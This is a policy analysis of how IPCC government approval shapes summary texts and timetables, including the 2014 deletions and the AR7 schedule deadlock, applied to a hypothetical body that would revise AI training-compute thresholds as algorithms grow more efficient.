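Some small states have found ways around the problem. Island states with shared interests divide the rooms among themselves and support each other's proposals. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four people to the 2023 session, three of them from the research institute Climate Analytics. A small country could likewise borrow specialists from a university for a threshold review, though it would have to check them for ties to developers.

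### Two threshold sentences on the screen

Suppose a threshold review body put these two illustrative sentences before governments. The first uses Anson Ho's best guess for the yearly efficiency gain.

- *The estimate:* "The training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold (low confidence)."
- *The number:* "The threshold should fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP after one year."

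IPCC delegates would strike out the second as prescriptive, so suppose also that governments have given this body a mandate to recommend a threshold.

| Sentence | Objection from the floor | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | The studies cover language models, not all AI | Authors, by adding "for language models" |
| Estimate | The best-known figure is threefold | Authors, by explaining that it covers only pre-training and giving both figures |
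| Estimate | Small training runs gain much less | Authors, who could add a caveat if the chapters support it |
| Estimate | Developers trained their models for the tests | Authors, in part, by recalculating without the suspect tests |
| Estimate | "About tenfold" is too uncertain to print, so give only the range | Governments, because the range alone is also accurate |
| Number | 10^24 would cover our universities | Authors can count the projects, but governments must decide whether the burden is acceptable |
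| Number | The rule should cover only the most advanced models | Governments |
| Number | The body should protect against a fiftyfold gain, not a tenfold one | Governments |

The estimate would probably survive in some form. Delegates could give each side something by narrowing it to language models, adding a caveat about small runs and putting the threefold figure in a footnote, much as they did with land-use emissions. But a government that wanted a high threshold might raise the fifth objection in the table, and the authors would have no rule to stop it. Deleting "about tenfold" would leave a statement that was true but that nobody could use to calculate a threshold.

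The authors would have even less control over the second sentence. They usually defend the text by objecting that the chapters do not support a proposed change. But with a gain of between twofold and fiftyfold, the chapters are compatible with any threshold from 2 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Delegates could settle on any threshold in that range, and the authors could not call it unscientific.

Suppose one group of countries insisted on 10^24 and another on 5 × 10^24. Settling on the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would give about 2.2 × 10^24, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 4.5. If Ho's uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, there is roughly a 74% chance that the true gain is higher. By the rule from the last section, governments would have treated missing dangerous models as only a third as harmful as burdening harmless ones. They might want that weighting, but they would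 have adopted it without anyone in the room arguing for it.

Delegates can compromise on prose in ways they can't on a numerical threshold. They can add "in some regions", replace "will" with "can", split a sentence in two or move half of it to a footnote, and each government can then stress the part it likes. A training run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP is either above or below the threshold, and a footnote can't change that. Governments could still bargain over when the new threshold applies or whether to exempt universities, but they would then be negotiating a regulation, and the scientists on the podium have no special knowledge of what to concede.

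The IPCC withdrew its investment figure without changing any country's legal duties, but if delegates deleted the new threshold, the old one would stay in force and become more outdated every year. A government that opposed any reduction could keep the old threshold just by objecting until the meeting ended. The other governments could record its dissent and go ahead, but if that government hosted a leading developer, the new threshold would not apply in the country where it mattered most.

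Fixing the percentile in the mandate would remove part of this problem. The second sentence would then follow from the first by arithmetic, and the chair could rule most objections to it out of order. Delegates would fight over the first sentence instead. If they got "about tenfold" changed to "about fivefold" and the rule used the median, the threshold would double to 2 × 10^24. A government with a company planning a run of 1.5 × 10^24 would have an incentive to push for that change, because it would put the run below the threshold.

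### Warning signs for the chair

A chair running such a session should watch for several things:

- Delegates have approved very little by the halfway point. The 2022 session had approved 3% and overran by days, so the chair should move the worst disputes into contact groups well before then.
- Delegates stop asking whether the chapters support a wording and start asking whether the chapters rule it out. With a range as wide as twofold to fiftyfold, the chapters rule out almost nothing.
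- One delegation's technical objections all push the threshold the same way. Some may still be right, so the chair should ask the authors to answer each on its merits and show everyone what it would do to the number.
- Somebody proposes a threshold but cannot say which efficiency gain and which percentile it assumes. It is then probably a bargaining position.
- A sentence keeps collecting qualifiers. The chair can ask a member of staff to calculate a threshold from it, and if that is no longer possible, the delegates have deleted the finding without saying so.
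- A delegation reopens text from a huddle it did not attend. Before treating this as obstruction, the chair should find out whether it had anybody free to go.
- Seats are empty late at night. Staff should count the delegations present, and the chair should leave the estimate and the number until morning, even if the room is silent and everyone wants to go home.

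## What government approval does to accuracy and acceptance

Government approval usually makes an IPCC summary longer and sometimes makes it clearer. Delegates have also cut accurate findings that could have weakened their position in climate negotiations. Approval is supposed to commit governments to the result, but in 2018 four governments refused to welcome a report they had approved two months earlier. Anyone who wants to copy the procedure for compute thresholds needs to know how much it reduces accuracy and how much it commits governments to the result.

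### How summaries change between draft and final text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) provides the most thorough count of the changes. It compares the draft that governments received for written comment with the final version for all eight SPMs in the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports (AR4 and AR5). Every summary grew by between 17% and 53%, excluding figures and tables. The average AR5 summary grew from 8,309 words to 10,518. Four summaries gained figures and two lost some.

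The researchers also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. In six summaries the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17, so authors and delegates added about six words or more for each one they cut. The ratio was much higher for AR4's summary on impacts (0.47) and AR5's on mitigation (0.33), whose approval sessions were unusually tense. The data don't show whether the tension led to the cuts or the authors had rewritten so much beforehand that delegates arrived annoyed.

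For AR5, the team also measured passages on politically sensitive subjects.

| Passage in the AR5 summaries | Words in draft | Words in final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on dangerous climate change, impacts summary | 445 | 593 | +33% |
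| Box on dangerous climate change, synthesis summary | 156 | 0 | −100% |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 | −66% |

Most of these passages got longer, so political sensitivity does not usually lead to deletion. In 2014, governments considered the two boxes on dangerous climate change, which covered similar material. Only one survived, which suggests that the chairing and mood of a session matter as well as the subject.

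But word counts are a poor measure of changes in meaning. Removing "very" from "very likely" deletes one word and lowers the stated probability from at least 90% to at least 66%. Mach and colleagues therefore assigned up to two purposes to each of the 886 revisions to the AR5 summary on impacts. Authors had made 598 of these revisions before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 were made during the session.

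Clarity and scientific rigour accounted for 38% of the purposes before the session but 23% during it. Relevance to policy rose from 6% to 15%, and adding missing examples or concepts rose from 8% to 15%. Changing how heavily the text qualified a finding made up 6% of the purposes during the session, which is mildly reassuring, but the published totals do not separate changes that weakened a finding from those that strengthened it.

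Three of the four researchers had edited the report whose summary they classified, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group. They knew why they had made each change, but an outsider might have classed some of their improvements in clarity as concessions. Gabriel Chan, who worked on the AR5 mitigation report, said in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the study matched his experience but did not test how well the final summaries represented the full reports.

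The evidence on readability is mixed. Scores on a standard formula based on word and sentence length improved in four of the eight summaries. Most summaries also gained words that connect ideas, which helps readers who are new to a subject. The IPCC's summaries did about as well on several measures as professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US government, but used more abstract language.

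An earlier study by Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues concluded that approval often made summaries harder to read. Mach and colleagues reply that the study counted chapter references as ordinary prose. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on an IPCC lead author's experience, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after critical comments. Readability formulas would miss that problem, since a vague sentence can be short and easy to read.

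### The mitigation summary of 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the AR5 summary on mitigation. The draft included figures that showed emissions by country group, with some groups defined by income. Under the Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had emission targets. Grouping countries by income would have drawn attention to the rapid growth of emissions in China and other middle-income countries while governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement.

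The written comments on the draft show how each side wanted to present the data. The IPCC removed most country names, but Hughes could often tell which side a comment came from. One commenter who took the developed countries' position objected to a statement about those countries' historical responsibility, arguing that developing countries had produced 48% of all greenhouse gas emissions between 1850 and 2010. China, whose name was left in, complained that the draft emphasised recent emissions and neglected emissions per person. Both sides could cite accurate numbers, but the numbers they chose supported different answers to who should pay.

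A contact group worked on the problem for three days without success, and governments deleted the figures and the related text. Mach and colleagues count three deleted figures and ten panels deleted from other figures, while Hughes counts four deleted figures. Governments that opposed the income groups said openly that they worried policymakers would use the summary in the climate negotiations.

The section on international cooperation lost two-thirds of its words in the same session. De Pryck mentions a paragraph on the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol as one source of conflict. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped draft the section, complained in a letter to the IPCC's leaders and later published the letter on his blog with the deleted text. Hughes quotes him calling the process "exceptionally frustrating". Stavins wrote that government representatives, meeting in small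 groups, "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances".

Stavins was in the room, so his letter is good evidence of what delegates said, though he was also defending his own work. Two years later he sounded more sympathetic. He told Inside Climate News that many delegates had been negotiating a treaty on the same subjects, and that asking them to validate the text quickly "may just have been an impossible task".

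Governments could not suppress the evidence altogether, because it remained in the chapters and several authors published the deleted figures in *Science* that summer. After the dispute, according to De Pryck, some researchers wanted the IPCC to promote the chapters and the longer technical summaries, whose language governments are less likely to have weakened. Others wanted separate bodies to handle the most controversial political questions. Navroz Dubash and two co-authors argued instead that scientists should keep working with governments on the summaries and learn to anticipate how governments will read the data.

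### Leaked drafts and the 2023 summary

Journalists who compared leaked drafts of AR6 reports with the published texts reached harsher conclusions. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* described several of these investigations after the 2023 synthesis session. Countries that produce fossil fuels or meat had reportedly removed or softened references to the harm these products do, and secured more favourable language on technologies that capture carbon dioxide from smokestacks or remove it from the air.

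Fielder Cook (2023), who followed the session for the Quakers' UN office, reported that the draft lost a high-confidence sentence saying that urgent, feasible and fair near-term policies were already available at scale. Several governments tried to keep the sentence, but after hours of discussion it stayed out. Neither the summary nor the full report mentioned meat, and the phrase "plant-based" appeared only in a footnote.

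Comparing a leaked draft with the final text can show that a phrase disappeared, but not who removed it. In the one summary that Mach and colleagues traced in full, authors made two-thirds of the revisions before the delegates met. A reporter with only the first draft and the final version might have blamed the delegates for every revision. The reporters were also looking for weakened passages, so their work cannot show how often governments left a finding alone or made it stronger. An eyewitness account such as Fielder Cook's is better evidence of what happened in the session, but it covers only the disputes the witness chose to report.

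Leaving out meat does not contradict any scientific evidence, although some press reports claimed that the changes did so directly. The omission may still mislead readers about which measures would help, because a summary can give a biased picture through what it omits even if every sentence is accurate. The distinction between contradicting evidence and omitting it mattered in 2023 because the draft repeated text from earlier AR6 reports, often word for word. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates still had to agree which findings were most important for policymakers.

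### Does approval make findings too cautious?

Critics of line-by-line approval say it makes findings more cautious, because a government that wants less action can hold up the text until the others accept a weaker version. Plenty of evidence shows that governments try. Hughes reports that in 1990 the American delegation wanted the first assessment to stress uncertainty, and Soviet delegates wanted more caveats and a mention of possible benefits to farming. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to qualify the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, including by proposing to delete "very".

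That attempt failed, and the approved summary kept "very likely". But at the session on climate impacts a few weeks later, a lead author reportedly walked out after objections from the same two governments had lowered the stated certainty of another finding. Accounts of the incident differ.

Other governments use the sessions to support the authors or to stress urgency. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago often did so, and together they made 6% of the interventions that the Bulletin recorded in the three AR6 working group sessions. Developing countries also use the sessions to challenge a text written largely by scientists from richer countries. A third of those who drafted the AR5 and AR6 working group summaries were from the United States, Germany and Britain. A government that objects to how a figure groups countries may not be disputing how serious climate change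 is.

Defenders of the procedure point to the authors' veto over unsupported wording. The veto probably explains why governments rarely get a number changed, but it did not stop the 2014 figures from being removed, even though the chapters supported them.

Approval also leaves the chapters largely intact, so specialists can find whatever governments cut from the summary, but few other people will look. One author told Hughes that, in most cases, only reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter. A minister's adviser is more likely to rely on the summary.

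The argument that approval makes summaries clearer is even weaker. Many edits help readers, but a summary can become easier to read and still lose its most awkward finding. Greater length isn't always an improvement either. Mach and colleagues think the added words mostly make summaries more useful to policymakers, but Hughes suspects that some governments lengthened the 2022 mitigation summary to make its message harder to spread.

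Scientists can also be too cautious without pressure from governments. AR4 projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow. In a 2012 study of the decision, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer attributed the missing projection for West Antarctica to new evidence and to the way authors were organised into writing groups, so removing government approval would not have restored it.

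None of these studies measures the overall direction of the bias. To measure it, independent researchers would have to compare the numbers and confidence ratings in the chapters with those in the draft and final summaries, and record which way each one moved. The existing evidence suggests that approval distorts a summary mainly through omission, and that the sentences that remain are usually accurate.

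### Does approval commit governments?

IPCC leaders often justify government approval by the commitment it creates. De Pryck recounts that in 2009 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that governments had "full ownership" of AR4 because all of them had approved it. In the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science for climate action*, the current chair, Jim Skea, made the broader claim that consensus between scientists and policymakers is a prerequisite for effective policy.

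Nearly every country belongs to the IPCC, so nobody can compare governments that approved its findings with similar ones that did not. Governments also differ in how much they take part. On average, 111 governments attended the synthesis approvals that Hughes examined, and only 42 attended every one. In an IPCC survey, six of nineteen developing and transition countries had not reviewed any part of the Third or Fourth Assessment. A government that neither read the draft nor attended the session is unlikely to feel much ownership of the findings.

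The best evidence for commitment comes from the years before the Paris Agreement. In 2013 the AR5 summary on physical science included a carbon budget for keeping warming below 2°C. *Changing climate change*, a study of the carbon budget's path through the IPCC, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the emphasis on cumulative emissions. One complaint was that a figure ignored greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The summary's authors had prepared for resistance.

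The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. The final text put it at about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon since the late nineteenth century for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, or about 790 billion after allowing for other gases. A politically awkward number can therefore survive line-by-line approval. But the budget did not specify any country's share, whereas a compute threshold would make the consequences clear to any country with an affected developer.

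Two years later, governments agreed in Paris to assess their collective progress using the "best available science", which in practice meant the IPCC's. This shows that they rely on its reports, but not that approving a report changed what they wanted. For the 1.5°C goal, the political demand largely came before the IPCC's assessment. Caribbean and other vulnerable states had campaigned for the goal since at least 2009, the Paris Agreement included it in 2015, and governments then asked the IPCC to study it. Hughes describes scientists and negotiators passing ideas back and forth.

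Courts have used IPCC findings against governments that had endorsed them. De Pryck notes that campaign groups use the approved summaries as legal evidence. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. That figure was the lower end of the 25% to 40% range that AR4 had published for developed countries. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice recorded that participants generally agreed that IPCC reports are the best available science on climate change.

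The Dutch case is weaker evidence for line-by-line approval than it looks. The range came from a box in a chapter, not from the approved summary, and governments had accepted the chapter without discussing its wording. The court also relied on later decisions at UN climate conferences in which governments had cited the range. If courts will use an accepted chapter in this way, a threshold estimate might carry legal weight without line-by-line negotiation.

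Governments approved the special report on 1.5°C of warming in South Korea in October 2018. That December, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused. De Pryck writes that they were concerned others could use it to call for more stringent action. In the end, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it.

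The four governments did not withdraw their approval of the findings. They fought over a verb instead, perhaps because their approval made it harder to attack the science. They evidently thought the verb mattered, and the United States had already said on the record in October that approving the summary did not mean endorsing it. Approval therefore seems to limit what a government can comfortably say about the evidence, while leaving it free to reject the consequences. It did not stop the United States from leaving the IPCC in 2026.

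Even in a supportive country, agreement among officials may not reach legislators. Britain has been one of the IPCC's most active members since the beginning, yet its members of parliament underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025). Knowing the date would not necessarily make them support a policy, but legislators who have not absorbed a finding are unlikely to feel bound by their delegation's approval of it.

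### Who would push an efficiency estimate up or down

Governments that approved an estimate of algorithmic efficiency gains would also be indirectly deciding whom to regulate, since a higher estimate means a lower threshold.

| Government's situation | Estimate it would prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic company plans a training run just below the current threshold | Low | The run stays outside the rule |
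| Its universities and small firms train mid-sized models | Low | They avoid the cost of compliance |
| Its leading developers are already far above the threshold | Possibly high | A lower threshold would burden foreign rivals |
| It has no large developers and fears harm from abroad | High | The rule would catch more dangerous models |

China might be in the first two groups and the United States in the third. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses the Chinese open models Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-5, while a threshold of 10^24 covers all three. A Chinese delegation would have a reason to argue that algorithms are improving slowly. An American one that accepted regulation at all might argue that they are improving quickly, and both could cite respectable studies.

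Pressure from both sides would not necessarily balance out, because the old threshold stays in force if the talks fail.

Suppose the existing threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and five governments' ideal thresholds for next year are 2 × 10^23, 10^24, 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24. Each government will accept any number closer to its ideal, on a logarithmic scale, than 10^25 is. The median ideal is 10^24, but the most reluctant government will accept nothing below about 8.1 × 10^24. Consensus can therefore lower the threshold by at most about 19%, which would match only a 1.2-fold improvement in efficiency over the year.

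Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper liked the idea of a body like the IPCC that would combine separate risk models into one assessment. But they warned that the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. A body for AI would face the same pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems as less dangerous.

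As evidence, the workshop report says the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. This does not show that governments were responsible, since the scientists' own caution could have the same effect. The warning about incentives is more convincing.

The participants thought a smaller, more specialised body might work better but could struggle to win trust or get the information it needed, so they did not conclude that governments should stay out. A threshold review body that depended on governments for access to developers' records could not ignore them.

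### Would a government find an approved number harder to reject?

The effect of government approval probably depends on whether governments approve the estimate or the threshold. A government that had approved an estimate of "about tenfold a year" would find it awkward to claim in later treaty talks that the gain was only threefold. It could still argue that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cost its companies too much, or that the risk did not justify the burden. The four governments in Katowice did something similar when they resisted the use of the science without disputing the science itself.

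Governments would find it harder to back out later if they approved the threshold itself, because they would have to explain why they opposed a number they had already accepted. They would therefore fight harder before accepting it and have more reason to weaken the text. In 2014 delegates removed figures because they expected others to use them in the next negotiation. Governments might also add disclaimers, as the United States did in 2018.

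Approval could have more practical effect where a law already requires regulators to keep a threshold up to date, as the EU's AI Act does. If the EU's member governments had all approved an estimate of tenfold a year, the Commission would find it hard to defend an unchanged threshold in public, and perhaps in court. Critics would have much weaker grounds for challenging a threshold if the law fixed the number and imposed no duty to revise it.

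The choice of delegates matters too. IPCC delegates come from bodies as different as weather services and foreign ministries. If an AI safety institute approved an estimate on a government's behalf, the trade ministry could later object that nobody had consulted it. Approval would carry more weight within the government if it sent the officials responsible for the threshold. But those officials would have a conflict of interest like the one Stavins blamed for part of the trouble in 2014, when delegates approving the text were also negotiating a treaty on the same subject.

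## Fitting the review to the pace of algorithmic progress

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years (ETV Bharat, *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports*, 2026). The last one took nearly eight years, from October 2015 to July 2023 (CarbonCopy, *Between urgency and inclusion*). If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years and 5 × 10^21 after seven, so a review on that cycle would be too slow to be useful to a regulator. The IPCC's special reports are a fairer comparison, because each covers one subject and takes two to three years.

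### Where the months go

At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. They approved its summary 34 months later. The table divides that time into stages, and the last column illustrates how long each stage might take in a threshold review that repeats the same task with a permanent team.

| Stage | Dates for the 1.5°C report | Mainly whose time | Months | Months in a threshold review |
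|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and acceptance by the IPCC | December 2015 to April 2016 | Governments | 4 | 0 |
| Scoping and agreement on the outline | April to October 2016 | Governments | 6 | 0 |
| Nominating and selecting authors | October 2016 to March 2017 | Governments and Bureau | 4.5 | 0 |
| First draft | March to July 2017 | Authors | 5 | 1.5 |
| First review | August to September 2017 | Expert reviewers | 2 | 1, with governments |
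| Second draft | September 2017 to January 2018 | Authors | 3.5 | 0 |
| Second review | January to February 2018 | Experts and governments | 1.5 | 0 |
| Final draft | February to June 2018 | Authors | 3 | 1 |
| Written comments on the summary | June to July 2018 | Governments | 2 | 1 |
| Last changes and approval session | August to October 2018 | Authors and governments | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 34 | 5 |

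Authors spent about a third of the time writing, and the two reviews of the full text took only three and a half months. Governments took ten months to agree on what they wanted and another four and a half months to comment on the summary and approve it, although the authors were also redrafting for part of that time.

The special report on cities is slower than the 1.5°C report. According to the IPCC, governments agreed its outline at a session that ended on 2 August 2024 and plan to approve the report in March 2027, about 31 months later. The 1.5°C report took 24 months from agreed outline to approval. The cities report also waited much longer for its outline, since the Panel first decided to produce it in April 2016.

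The main AR7 reports started even more slowly. The cycle began in July 2023, according to Carbon Brief, but the authors did not meet until December 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a compute threshold set at the start of those 28 months would have been thirteen times too high by the end.

A threshold review body could skip most of this preparation because it would answer the same question every time. Governments could agree on one outline for all reviews and appoint the experts for several years. Drafting would also be quicker, since the experts would mostly rerun a calculation on new models, whereas the 1.5°C report cited more than 6,000 publications. Slow work such as replication would have to be done between reviews, because a single training run of 10^23 FLOP, for example, would occupy a hundred H100 chips for about a month.

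Merging the two reviews is a real loss, because nobody outside the team would then check how the authors had handled the comments. However, a second review does not guarantee a correction, as the Himalayan glacier case showed, and a body that reports every six months can correct a mistake at the next review. The illustrative timetable keeps the two four-week comment periods that the IPCC uses for its Technical Papers.

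After those five months, the new number still has to become law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a change made by the Commission, and either can extend this by another three. Even with a fast review, at least eight months would therefore pass between the newest evidence and the threshold taking effect.

### How long a threshold stays usable

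If the yearly efficiency gain is g, a threshold that nobody revises is too high by a factor of g^t after t years. To find when the error reaches a factor of r, set g^t equal to r and take logarithms:

T = ln r / ln g

With a threefold gain, for example, a threshold becomes ten times too high after 2.30 ÷ 1.10 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months. The table uses four of the published estimates of the gain, from the most widely quoted to the highest.

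| Yearly gain | Months until twice too high | Months until ten times too high | Error after 5 months | Error after 31 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | 25 | 1.6-fold | 17-fold |
| 6 | 4.6 | 15 | 2.1-fold | 100-fold |
| 16 | 3.0 | 10 | 3.2-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 60 | 2.0 | 7 | 5.5-fold | 39,000-fold |

If a body worked at the pace of the cities report, its threshold would be 17 times too high by the time the body delivered it, even on the estimate with the slowest algorithmic progress.

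Governments have to decide how large an error they can tolerate. Suppose the legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the right threshold has fallen to 10^24, the law misses the open models Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Llama 4 Scout. If it has fallen just to 5 × 10^24, the law misses only GLM-5.

The time between reviews has to be much shorter than T, because the evidence is already old when a new number takes effect. With a lag of eight months and a review every year, a threshold's evidence is twenty months old when the next one replaces it. The threshold is then about six times too high at a threefold gain and twenty times too high at a sixfold gain. To stay within a factor of ten at a sixfold gain, the body would have to replace the number every seven months. At sixteenfold, it would have only two months between revisions. At sixtyfold, no timetable would work, because the error would pass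 a factor of ten before the first number took effect.

The experts could do better by calculating the right threshold for the middle of the period in which it will apply, rather than for the date of their evidence. In the yearly example, the middle is fourteen months after the evidence. With a threefold gain, the threshold would then start out about 1.7 times too low and end up about 1.7 times too high. If the experts assumed a threefold gain and the true gain was sixfold, the final error would be 5.5-fold, which is still much better than twentyfold. The drawback is that for the first half of each period, developers would face a rule slightly stricter than current methods justify. They would certainly complain, and with more reason if the experts had overestimated the gain.

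### Six sessions without a timetable for AR7

All of this assumes that governments will agree to a schedule and keep to it. According to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026), governments in earlier IPCC cycles routinely accepted the schedule that the scientists recommended. They have argued about the AR7 schedule since January 2024.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The second ends in late 2028 at COP33, that year's UN climate conference. Some governments want all three working group reports before then, and others want at least one to come later.

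The IPCC anticipated that its cycle of about seven years would not align with a stocktake every five. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the Panel began discussing the mismatch in 2017. The Panel considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and adding special reports for each stocktake. The task group that studied these options deadlocked.

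| Session | Date | What happened to the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | January 2024 | Governments agreed which reports to produce and set the Synthesis Report for 2029, but gave the other three no dates |
| Sofia | July to August 2024 | The scientists leading the working groups proposed May, June and July–August 2028; governments did not agree |
| Hangzhou | February to March 2025 | Governments agreed the outlines but no dates |
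| Lima | October 2025 | The scientists offered a longer schedule ending in September 2028; neither side moved |
| Bangkok | March 2026 | The timetable was not on the provisional agenda; governments added it on the first day and failed again |
| Addis Ababa | October 2026 | Governments reduced seven options to four, and the chair suspended the session |

Delegates in Istanbul worked through the last night, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024), and the Hangzhou session ended more than thirty hours late. By the Lima session, the dispute had begun to affect other business. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reported "fraught deliberations" there over matters that had once been routine.

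### The arguments for 2028 and 2029

European countries, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American governments want all the reports in 2028, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, which summarises reporting by Climate Home News. These governments argue that the stocktake will shape the next round of national climate targets and should be based on current science. AR6 was ready for the first stocktake in 2023. Just before the Addis Ababa session, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island governments wrote that separating UN policy from the IPCC's evidence would undermine efforts against climate change.

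About a dozen developing countries and Russia want a later schedule. Carbon Brief names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as among the loudest of them, and ETV Bharat adds China. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests, gives their reasons in the most detail:

- India said that its concern was the meaningful participation of scientists from developing countries. It also argued that the IPCC exists to inform the world about climate change in general, and should not fit its work to one UN process.
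- Saudi Arabia objected to approval sessions close together, overlapping reviews and clashes with other UN meetings, which small government teams could not handle.
- Russia wanted more time for authors and reviewers. It thought the risk that authors would drop out or the literature go out of date was minimal.
- Kenya wanted any schedule to ensure that developing countries were adequately represented.

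Delegates in Addis Ababa ended with four options on the table.

| Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III | Months from outlines to last report | Ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 42 | All three |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 43 | All three, narrowly |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 47 | Two |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 52 | One |

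The complaint about haste has some basis. AR6 took 55 months to get from the outlines to the last working group report, partly because of the pandemic. The 2028 schedules would cut that by twelve or thirteen months. Even so, only the Working Group I report would be ready by the time the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. India pointed out in Addis Ababa that, according to the chair's own paper, publishing all three reports by June was no longer feasible.

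The dates also count somewhat against the later camp. Its preferred July schedule, in the last row, leaves three months between the reports of Working Groups II and III. The schedule ending in February 2029 leaves five and spaces all three reports more evenly, so a government worried mainly about overlapping reviews might be expected to prefer it. The July schedule gives authors and reviewers more time in total, so choosing it does not prove bad faith. But it is also the only one of the four that keeps both the impacts and the mitigation reports away from COP33.

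Other participants have said they doubt the official reasons. Bart van den Hurk, a co-chair of Working Group II, suspects deliberate delay, according to Nieuws.nl's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027* (2026). In a Climate Home News report carried by the Pacific news agency PINA, three delegates said that China and some richer developing countries seemed to fear that the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions. These are opinions about motives, partly from anonymous delegates who may belong to the opposing camp. Algeria, China, Egypt, India and Kenya were among those who objected when the timetable was missing from the Bangkok agenda, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. Their objection fits poorly with these opinions, because governments that only wanted delay could have kept quiet.

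### From Addis Ababa to the online session in December

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, warned in April 2026 that governments could have the reports by the end of 2028 only if they agreed on a timetable by the end of 2026. He opened the October session by presenting three options and saying that compromise was unavoidable. India complained that the paper labelled options with the names of the governments behind them, and Saudi Arabia questioned its accuracy. Skea set up a contact group on the second day, but it did not work past its allotted hours until the day before the session was due to end, when the new options appeared.

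On Friday evening, 16 October, Skea suspended the session. Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kenya had asked for the suspension, according to UA.News' summary of Deutsche Welle's reporting, *Next climate report may be postponed until 2029*. Some delegates from developing countries and small islands had already left to catch flights.

Governments also left without a budget for 2027. Nobody could cost the remaining work without knowing how long it would last. The IPCC was already short of money. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* estimates that the United States, which ordered its withdrawal in January, had supplied about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988. Months earlier, according to the minutes in IPCC (2026), a working group co-chair had asked the IPCC's leaders for assurance that an authors' meeting planned for early 2027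 could go ahead. A long-time IPCC participant writing in Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026) accused several governments of using consensus as a "procedural brake" and warned that the trust fund could run out by 2028.

AR7 authors replied with an open letter, which Schleussner (2026) posted as *We will keep working* on 19 October. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors had signed it by then, from 36 countries including India and China. They promised to keep working on the reports and argued that an assessment cannot serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it should inform. They also said they could meet the schedule without becoming less thorough or inclusive. This is useful evidence against the claim that scientists in developing countries need the delay. But fewer than one in five authors had signed, and those who felt overworked had little reason to.

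COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey in November, did not settle the timetable either, according to New Vision's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026). The IPCC's governments met again online from 1 to 3 December. They agreed on a budget for 2027, so work on all the reports can continue, but postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea called the mood of the talks an encouraging sign of the IPCC's resilience.

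By his own earlier estimate, though, the deadline for a 2028 schedule was about to pass. The authors are still working towards 2028, and two of the three working groups were preparing to send out their first drafts for review in October. Governments could perhaps still save that schedule in Singapore. If they don't, the governments that wanted 2029 will get most of what they asked for without having persuaded anyone.

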